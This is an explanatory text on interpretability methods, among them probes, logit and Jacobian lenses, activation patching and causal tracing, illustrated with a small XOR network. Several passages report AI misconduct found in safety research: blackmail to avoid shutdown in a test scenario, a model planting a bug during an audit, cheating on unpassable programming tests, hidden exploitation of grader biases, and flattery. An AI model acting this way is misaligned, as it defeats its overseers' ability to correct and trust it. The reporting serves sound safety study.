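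The same thing happens in the XOR network when a probe predicts x2 from s and h3. Since s = x1 + x2 and h3 = x1, the best decoder is s − h3. It gives h3 a weight of −1, even though h3 is unrelated to x2 when the four inputs are equally common. Conversely, a unit can carry the signal and still have a weight of zero, because a decoder needs only one of two units that carry identical copies.

Haufe and colleagues recommended calculating how strongly each unit varies with the decoder's output. In the example, a varies with a − b because both contain the signal, while b does not, provided the signal and the noise are independent. This identifies the units that carry the signal. It would still correctly mark h3 as carrying x1, so it doesn't show whether the network uses a unit.

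### Reading activations through the output layer

Probes need labeled examples and can only find properties that a researcher thought to look for. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels because it uses the model's own output layer. It applies the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix to an earlier state of the residual stream:

token scores at layer l = unembedding × rescale(stream after layer l)

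Each layer only adds to the stream, so these are the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Sorting them gives a list of words for each layer and position.

The layers that the logit lens skips do contribute to the output, and early layers can store information in directions that the output layer doesn't read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well in late layers but becomes less readable in earlier ones. A variant called the tuned lens trains a separate linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. The paper reports that on questions with an unstated middle step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the answer.

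Their own method, the *Jacobian lens*, corrects for the later layers with gradients. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that gives the effect of a small change in each number of one vector on each number of another. For every layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes in the residual stream affect its final state, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The lens is then

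token scores at layer l = unembedding × rescale(J × stream after layer l)

where J is the averaged Jacobian. If J changes nothing, this is just the logit lens.

Since gradients measure effects, this lens is less likely than a probe to pick up information that has no influence on the output. In the XOR network, the gradient of y with respect to h3 is 0 on every input, so a Jacobian lens would give h3 no weight, while a probe can decode x1 from it perfectly. But J is an average over many prompts, and averaging can hide a real influence. The gradient of y with respect to s switches from 1 to −1 at s = 1, so it averages 0 over values spread evenly from 0 to 2, even though s determines y completely. Averaging also means that a word that appears in the lens on one prompt may have no effect on the output for that prompt.

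### When the words in the lens matter

Gurnee and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, and supported several of their readings with interventions. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

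Across 50 questions of this kind, exchanging the middle step for a randomly chosen one produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the middle steps took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model worked out the animal before the number of legs.

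An experiment with Spanish text distinguishes more clearly between what can be decoded and what the model uses. The model received a passage in Spanish and one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the answers to the first two tasks in almost every trial. For example, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

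The model needs information about the language to continue a Spanish text, but it doesn't get that information from the representation that the lens reads. Similarly, x1 in the XOR network reaches the output through s, even though h3 holds a perfect copy of it. The test covered only eight passages, but the results differed sharply between the tasks.

A network can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so something in the network had to track their length. The lens showed almost no numbers during this task. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

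The share of the activations a representation takes up doesn't show how much it affects the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. In a task where the model thinks of an item and then names it, swapping in another item's version of this part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A probe trained on the whole pattern could succeed by relying mostly on the remainder, which has little effect on the answer.

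One intervention used a safety test with a fictional scenario, in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for these words, along with related directions, cut the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The directions therefore had some influence on the model's behavior.

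Other claims in the same paper rest on lens readings alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug and planted one, and "panic" and "fake" appeared in the lens as it did so. Gurnee and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the model before it was trained as an assistant. They tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure, but note that they haven't shown the failure causes the word, which might instead be a response to the instruction.

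### Descriptions in ordinary language

The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they are related. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its prompt contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They added the recorded activations to the model's internal state at the placeholders. They trained it on questions with known answers, including which words came just before or after the text where the activations were recorded and what instructions the other model had received.

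An oracle of this kind is a very flexible probe, so a correct answer may depend heavily on what the oracle already knows about language. Researchers can also train it directly only on questions whose answers they know. For other questions, such as what a model intends to do, they have to hope that its accuracy carries over.

A *natural language autoencoder* avoids the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The researchers report the result as

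fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average vector)

A value of 0 means the descriptions don't help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Before the main training, both copies train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This initial training gives a value of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

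According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement of the method, researchers use reconstruction because they can't directly check whether a description is accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction only shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, a verbalizer for the XOR network could write "both inputs are 1" for the input (1, 0) and "only x1 is 1" for (1, 1). Although both descriptions are false, a reconstructor that had learned this code would recover every activation exactly.

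The practice summaries and a penalty for departing from their style make such a code less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that a description usually gets the theme right but may invent details, such as a king who isn't mentioned in a text about his dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adds that the rate of false claims about the text does not fall as training continues.

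*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% result mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

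Other evidence supports the most convincing findings from these autoencoders. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, and they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

They also tested a description by editing it. The description of the activations at the end of a couplet's first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme about half the time, so activations at that point can influence the rhyme.

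But an intervention like this does not confirm every word of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned being tested more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and that making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions. They conclude that the method can detect a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the activations reflected only artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The objection applies equally to the word "fake" in the Jacobian lens. Removing that word's direction changes the model's behavior but doesn't establish that the direction represents a belief about being tested.

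### Reverse inference

Inferring a process from a word in a readout raises an old problem from brain imaging. Researchers would find activity in a region that earlier studies had linked to fear or language, and conclude that their subjects had been afraid or using language. Poldrack called this *reverse inference* in 2006 and argued that its strength depends on how selectively the region responds.

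Suppose a feature is active in 90% of cases in which a certain process takes place and 20% of cases in which it does not, and that the process takes place in 5% of all cases. In 1,000 cases, the process occurs 50 times, and the feature is active in 45 of them. It is also active in 190 of the other 950. Someone who sees the feature active should therefore give the process a probability of only

45 / (45 + 190) ≈ 19%

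The 90% alone is little help in inferring the process from the feature, because the inference also depends on how common the process is and how often the feature is active without it. If the process took place in half of all cases, it would be present in 82% of the cases where the feature was active. If the process stayed rare but the feature was active in only 1% of cases without the process, the figure would be 83%.

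Gurnee and colleagues compared a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its grading system and conceal this with a version that lacked that training. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the first model's Jacobian lens on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, but never in the second's. The logit lens found neither word on any of these prompts. The Jacobian lens results are good evidence that the words distinguish these two models. Estimating how often the same words appear for other reasons would require testing many more models without a hidden goal.

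Reverse inference also occurs in comparisons between language models and brains. Researchers fine-tuned Centaur, a language model, on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Its developers reported that this made its internal representations more similar to human brain activity. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity is not enough to infer a shared mental process, since people and the model also face the same tasks and choices. In their analysis of fMRI data, models without the extra training also reached high similarity, so a high score alone is little evidence of what the training did.

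### The dead salmon and the randomized network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations because it did not correct for the number of tests. In a scan with 150,000 voxels, a threshold that allows one false positive per 1,000 tests will produce about 150 of them by chance. One simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of voxels.

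*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with an untrained version of BERT with random weights. The researchers recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many patterns in each layer correlated with sentiment. Without a correction for the number of tests, some correlations were statistically significant. The researchers expect a standard correction would remove them.

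A harder problem is that a probe on a random network can really do better than chance. Random weights still turn different inputs into different activations. For example, give a hidden unit of the XOR network the random weights 0.7 and 0.2, so that its value is ReLU(0.7·x1 + 0.2·x2). On the four inputs it takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and a probe can read x1 from it perfectly. The trained unit h1 allows only 75%. Likewise, a random language model gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews. (Sparse autoencoders also find plausible features in random networks.)

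The paper therefore recommends a randomized-network control. A researcher makes B networks of the same design with random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each, and calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of randomized networks whose probe scores at least as well as the one on the trained network. If 3 of 100 randomized networks do so, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 in each half of the fraction prevents p from being 0 and keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold. With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. With 20, it is just under 0.05.

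The authors tried this on three tasks, with 100 randomized networks each:

- For sentiment, they trained probes on each layer of BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks. The advantage over them did grow in later layers.
- For parts of speech, they trained probes on individual words from 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the randomized networks.
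- For geography, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Here they kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. After passing through all the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the word vectors slightly, and by the end they were about 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones.

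The geography result is the clearest of the three. It indicates that training made location easier to read in later layers, but that most of what the probe found was already in the word vectors. If the probe had been compared with random guessing instead, everything it found would have been attributed to the network's later computation. There was no intervention on the location, so the result doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on it.

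A probe can fail the control even when the information is present. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the word vectors and which remain readable after passing through random layers. The control measures what training added, but a network can also use information that was there from the start. In the XOR network, x1 is available at the input whatever the weights are, so a probe for it there would score no better than in a randomized network, even though the output depends on x1.

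## Changing an activation to measure its effect

Probes and lenses only read activations, so researchers need interventions to learn whether an output depends on a unit. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect these interventions with *interventionism*, a philosophical account of causation. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. The definition doesn't specify what X should change to, and the result of an experiment often depends on that choice.

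### Ablation

An *ablation* removes a unit's contribution by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to the unit's activation on a randomly drawn input. Activation patching, which Maghsoudi and colleagues used on their speech decoder, instead uses the activation from a second input chosen for comparison.

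In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and an output of 0. Changing h2 on this input has the following effects:

| Method | Value written into h2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Resample ablation | 0 in three draws out of four, otherwise 1 | 2 or 0, on average 1.5 |
| Patching from (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

All four methods indicate that h2 lowers the output on (1, 1), but they give different estimates of how much. On (1, 0), where h2 is already 0, zero ablation leaves y at 1, while mean ablation lowers it to 0.5.

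Zero is a natural "off" value for h2, but not for every unit. If a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, later units have never received a 0 from it and may respond strongly to one. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives this as a reason to prefer the mean, which is the best general guess at an unknown value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which aimed to reduce a model to the components a task needs, found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

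But a mean can be unrealistic too, since no input gives h2 a value of 0.25. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this objection to both zeros and means, and uses values from other inputs instead. A mean may also fail to remove the information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the example of averaging separately at each token position. Only the longest prompt in the dataset reaches the last position, so the average there is that prompt's own activation.

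### Activation patching step by step

Patching from a chosen input allows a more specific question, because the two inputs can differ in a single respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with a *clean* prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a *corrupted* one, "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
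2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run. Recompute everything downstream.
4. Compare the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in the three runs.

Zhang and Nanda scale the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

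For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.25 in the patched run, the effect is 5.25 / 7 = 0.75. The researcher repeats the third step for each unit of interest. Testing every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small separately at each position of a ten-token prompt would take 368,640 runs, so researchers often patch whole heads or layers, or estimate the effects from gradients.

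### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the routes by which a cause reaches its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

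Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one. M(x) is the value of unit M on input x, and Y(x, m) is the output on x when M is forced to the value m. Then

- total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)
- direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x)
- indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)

The direct effect is what happens when the input changes but the unit keeps its old value. The indirect effect is what happens when only the unit changes. For h2 and a change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the three are

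- total effect = 0 − 1 = −1
- direct effect = 2 − 1 = +1
- indirect effect = −1 − 1 = −2

The second input raises the output by 1 through h1 and lowers it by 2 through h2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. In general, a remainder is left over, called the *interaction*:

interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect

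Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, using the ratio of two probabilities as the output. After "The nurse said that", the small model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. In a related task with pronouns, they changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights. Ten of the model's 144 heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144. The effect was not concentrated in this way in a version of the model with random weights.

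### Sufficiency and necessity

The procedure above, called *denoising*, restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, called *noising*, by writing a corrupted activation into a clean run. A unit was sufficient for the behavior in that context if restoring its activation brings the behavior back, and necessary if corrupting its activation destroys the behavior.

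Heimersheim and Nanda show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) how the two tests can disagree, using a pair of logic gates. The XOR network contains both gates, since h1 is positive when at least one input is 1 and h2 is positive only when both are. Take (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, and change x1 alone:

| | Is h1 positive? | Is h2 positive? |
|---|---|---|
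| Corrupted run, (0, 0) | No | No |
| x1 restored, (1, 0) | Yes | No |
| Clean run, (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| x1 corrupted, (0, 1) | Yes | No |

x1 is sufficient but not necessary for "at least one", and necessary but not sufficient for "both". Someone who only restored units would conclude that x1 has nothing to do with h2. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, similarly states that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information must have been elsewhere. But the unit may have held half of what was needed, or the network may have had a second copy. An ablation can also miss an important unit because later units make up for the loss.

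Zhang and Nanda only restored activations and left the comparison with corrupting them to others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, have since worked out the relation between the two. Restoring a unit gives the indirect effect as defined above. Corrupting it gives the indirect effect plus the interaction. (They call the second quantity the "natural indirect effect", a name Vig and colleagues use for the first, so published values with the same label may not be comparable.)

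The interaction disappears when everything after the unit is additive, as with the raw output of the XOR network. It can return if the output is reduced to whether y is above 0.5. Restoring h1 = 2 in a run on (0, 0) raises y from 0 to 2, so the answer changes from no to yes. Corrupting h1 to 0 in a run on (1, 1) lowers y from 0 to −2, but the answer stays no. Both experiments give h1 an effect of 2 on the raw output, but on the yes-or-no answer the first gives an effect of 1 and the second gives 0.

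Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models by each method. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings in GPT-2 small were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. In another task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A ranking of the most important heads may therefore depend mainly on which way the researcher patched, especially if the prompts differ greatly.

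A proposed circuit raises the same two issues on a larger scale. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, ablated everything except the proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone could reproduce the behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, asks for four results: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. This standard is sensible, although no single patching experiment comes close to meeting it.

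### How the corruption and the metric change the result

When Zhang and Nanda examined the technique in 2023, research groups corrupted prompts and scored outputs in different ways, often without comparing the methods. Some groups replaced the key words with similar ones, as in the Colosseum example, while others added random noise to the vectors that represent those words.

For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching MLP layers in groups produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. With replaced words, the peak nearly vanished; it was two to five times as high with noise. Both results are arithmetically correct, but only the noise result would lead researchers to claim that recall happens in a narrow band of layers.

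Zhang and Nanda suspected that adding noise breaks the mechanism it is supposed to test. In the John and Mary task, certain heads normally direct 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, these heads followed the swap and worked as before. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that guide their attention brought back the full logit difference after the swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

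They recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words where possible, and measuring logit differences instead of probabilities. Some heads reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, so restoring one should lower the model's score. But if corruption has already cut the probability of "Mary" to 3%, restoring such a head can lower it by at most three percentage points, which is easy to overlook. A logit difference has no lower limit, so it avoids this problem. It also cancels out the effect of heads that raise every name equally, which help the model produce a name but not choose the right one.

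The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" did not reveal most of the heads that copy the answer to the output, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed nearly all of them.

### States the network never reaches by itself

Patching h2 from (1, 0) into (1, 1) makes the XOR network return 2, which it never does on a real input, because the patch combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0. Each value occurs on some real input, but they never occur together. Both units depend on s, and any s large enough to make h1 equal 2 also makes h2 equal 1. To measure what h2 does separately from h1, a researcher has to break this dependence.

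In this network, the impossible state gives a correct answer. On (1, 1), h2 does subtract 2, exactly as its activation and output weight imply. But suppose the network had one more unit,

h4 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2 − 1)

and the output were y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h4. On all four inputs, h1 − 2·h2 is 0 or 1, so h4 is 0 and the network still computes XOR. With h2 patched to 0 on (1, 1), however, h4 becomes 1, and the output is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0. The output hasn't changed, so h2 looks irrelevant, although it is what keeps the output at 0 whenever the network runs undisturbed.

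Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a route like the one through h4 a *hidden pathway*. They are more worried about the opposite error, in which a hidden pathway produces the answer the researcher expected. In one of their examples, a small network classifies inputs as A or B. They shift the activations for B by the average difference between the classes, and the network then classifies both B inputs as A. But for one of them, the entire score comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the result is little evidence of how the network normally recognizes A.

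They also show that unnatural states are hard to avoid. If a class's activations fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, about 1.41 from its center. A similar argument holds for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They found that three common methods produce such states in practice.

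One reply is that many departures are harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which a state is unusual, the output is the same as for an ordinary state. Grant and colleagues accept this, but add that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A patch may support a claim about a whole layer's effect and still mislead about the steps inside that layer.

Researchers have also disputed how often real models contain hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models, using units that were inactive on every test prompt. They ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the added units off to identify exactly which successful interventions depended on them.

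Rejecting interventions that move activations too far from their natural values failed as a safeguard on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Simple distance measures did worse than chance in all four models, because the interventions that succeeded through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen's alternative forces later units back into the range they occupy in normal runs with the same answer, then checks how much of the result survives. In the modified XOR network, this would return h4 to 0 and reveal the missing effect of h2. The test worked well when individual later units left their usual range. It was much less reliable in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was new.

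In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their range. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one demanding setup, where a search had to find a direction that gave the expected answer while avoiding the directions most likely to be the real ones. The low figures are fairly reassuring about ordinary patching in the older models, although the test can miss unnatural combinations. The Qwen2.5-7B result is a reason not to trust an intervention just because an optimizer found one that works.

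### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The best-known application of patching concerns where a language model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the words for the subject, and restored activations from the clean run at one place at a time:

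tracing effect = P(Seattle, noised subject, activation restored) − P(Seattle, noised subject)

For this prompt, one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring an activation brings most of the probability back, that activation must carry information about the answer. On average, restoring MLP activations had the strongest effect in early and middle layers at the subject's last token.

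Meng and colleagues then used this result to edit facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer to make the model, for example, place the Space Needle in another city. The edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to rephrased prompts best in middle layers. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, it should work well at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was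 near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and other kinds of edits, with several editing methods. Layer choice explained less of the variation in these experiments, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an edit designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to produce the right answer from a noised subject.

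This can happen in the XOR network. Suppose we want to change the answer on (1, 1) from no to yes, again counting y above 0.5 as yes. Patching h3 doesn't change y on any input, because h3's output weight is 0, so tracing would never identify it. But raising that weight to 1 changes y on (1, 1) from 0 to 1 and leaves the other three answers unchanged.

Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language models, in which an edit in one layer may override information that other layers added to the residual stream. They conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, and they don't reject tracing as a way to find where activations carry a fact. Tracing correctly indicated that the last subject token is a good place to edit on average. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and short English prompts.

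Later work mostly supports the distinction. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares average tracing effects with editing success across the layers of two models that fill in missing words in any order. The two measures were closely correlated in one model (0.98) but much less in the other (0.33). Even the close match concerns averages, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. A small example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggests that the location also varies with how a single fact is phrased. For three phrasings about the Eiffel Tower and Paris, tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Some editing methods, including *Moir* (2026), still choose their layers by tracing.

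Tracing appears precise partly because researchers restore several layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighboring layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Such a peak measures the combined effect of the group of layers, and restoring single layers gave only a weak peak.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

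In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic both read and changed activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "afraid", "calm" or "desperate". They then ran the model on the stories, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted what the emotions had in common. They also removed directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector per emotion.

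The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In a message where a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the researchers raised only the stated dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding multiples of a vector to the residual stream while the model is working. In the previous section's scenario, where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to 0%. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they added it. Steering also changed which activities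 the model preferred and how readily it flattered users.

These results show that the directions can influence the model's choices, and the reductions are evidence that the directions matter even when they aren't boosted. The results don't establish how much of the original 22% was due to "desperate", since steering may push activations beyond their natural range. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but a larger amount reduced it because the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. A vector averaged from stories may also carry related information, such as urgency or high stakes, and the experiments don't fully separate these from desperation.

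Sofroniew and colleagues call this influence "functional emotions" and say the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The vectors came from stories about invented characters, and they also respond to users' emotions. An active "desperate" vector may therefore represent a character's or user's desperation rather than the model's own.

Millière and Buckner list three usual requirements for saying that an activation pattern represents something: it carries the information, it influences behavior in a way that fits the task, and it can be wrong. The emotion study gives good evidence for the first two. But a system that feels nothing could have a pattern that meets all three requirements for representing desperation, because a system can represent a state without being in it. Steering measures changes in what the model writes, and those results are compatible with the model having feelings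 or having none.

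## Computing attribution scores from gradients and sums

Patching gives the exact effect of each unit but takes one run per unit. Attribution methods can score every unit in a few passes through the network. They do this by making simplifying assumptions, so a score's reliability depends on whether those assumptions hold for that unit.

### Direct logit attribution

Since layers only add to a transformer's residual stream, a researcher can split a logit into one term for each addition. Let c1 to cn be the token's starting vector and the vectors the layers added to it, W the unembedding matrix's row for a token, and r the number by which the model divides the stream in its final rescaling. Then

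logit = (c1·W + c2·W + ... + cn·W) / r

Each term is one component's *direct logit attribution*. To explain why a model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", a researcher replaces W with the difference between its rows for the two tokens.

The method needs one forward pass and the model's weights. It compares each component with a baseline of zero, meaning a component that added nothing. The terms add up exactly only because r is fixed at its value from the original run, and that value depends on every component. Suppose the stream has two numbers, one head adds (3, 0), another adds (0, 4), and the final step rescales the total to length 1 by dividing by 5. A token with the row (1, 0) gets a logit of 0.6, all of it from the first head. The second head's direct attribution is 0, but without that head the model would divide by 3 and the logit would be 1.

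Direct attribution also leaves out a component's effects through later layers. In the XOR network, s doesn't appear in the formula for y, so it gets no score, although it determines y completely.

### Gradient times activation

A gradient takes in every route from a unit to the output, including the indirect ones. Multiplying it by the activation gives a simple score:

score = a × (gradient of y with respect to a)

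Computing activation times gradient for all units together takes one forward pass and one backward pass. For h1, h2 and h3, this score equals activation times output weight. For s on the input (1, 1), the activation is 2 and the gradient is −1, so the score is −2.

If the score is an estimate of what s contributes compared with a value of zero, it is wrong here. It implies that setting s to 0 would raise y by 2, but y is 0 at both s = 2 and s = 0. The estimate assumes that the slope stays at −1 between those points, but it changes to +1 below s = 1.

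### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* allow for a changing slope by averaging it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The researcher picks a baseline input b, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero, and moves in a straight line from b to the real input x. The score for input number i is

score = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient of y with respect to x_i along the line

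The scores add up to y(x) − y(b), a property called *completeness*. If we cut the line into short steps, y changes on each step by roughly the sum of each input's gradient times that input's movement. Adding up the changes in y over all the steps gives y(x) − y(b), and adding up the products gives the sum of the scores.

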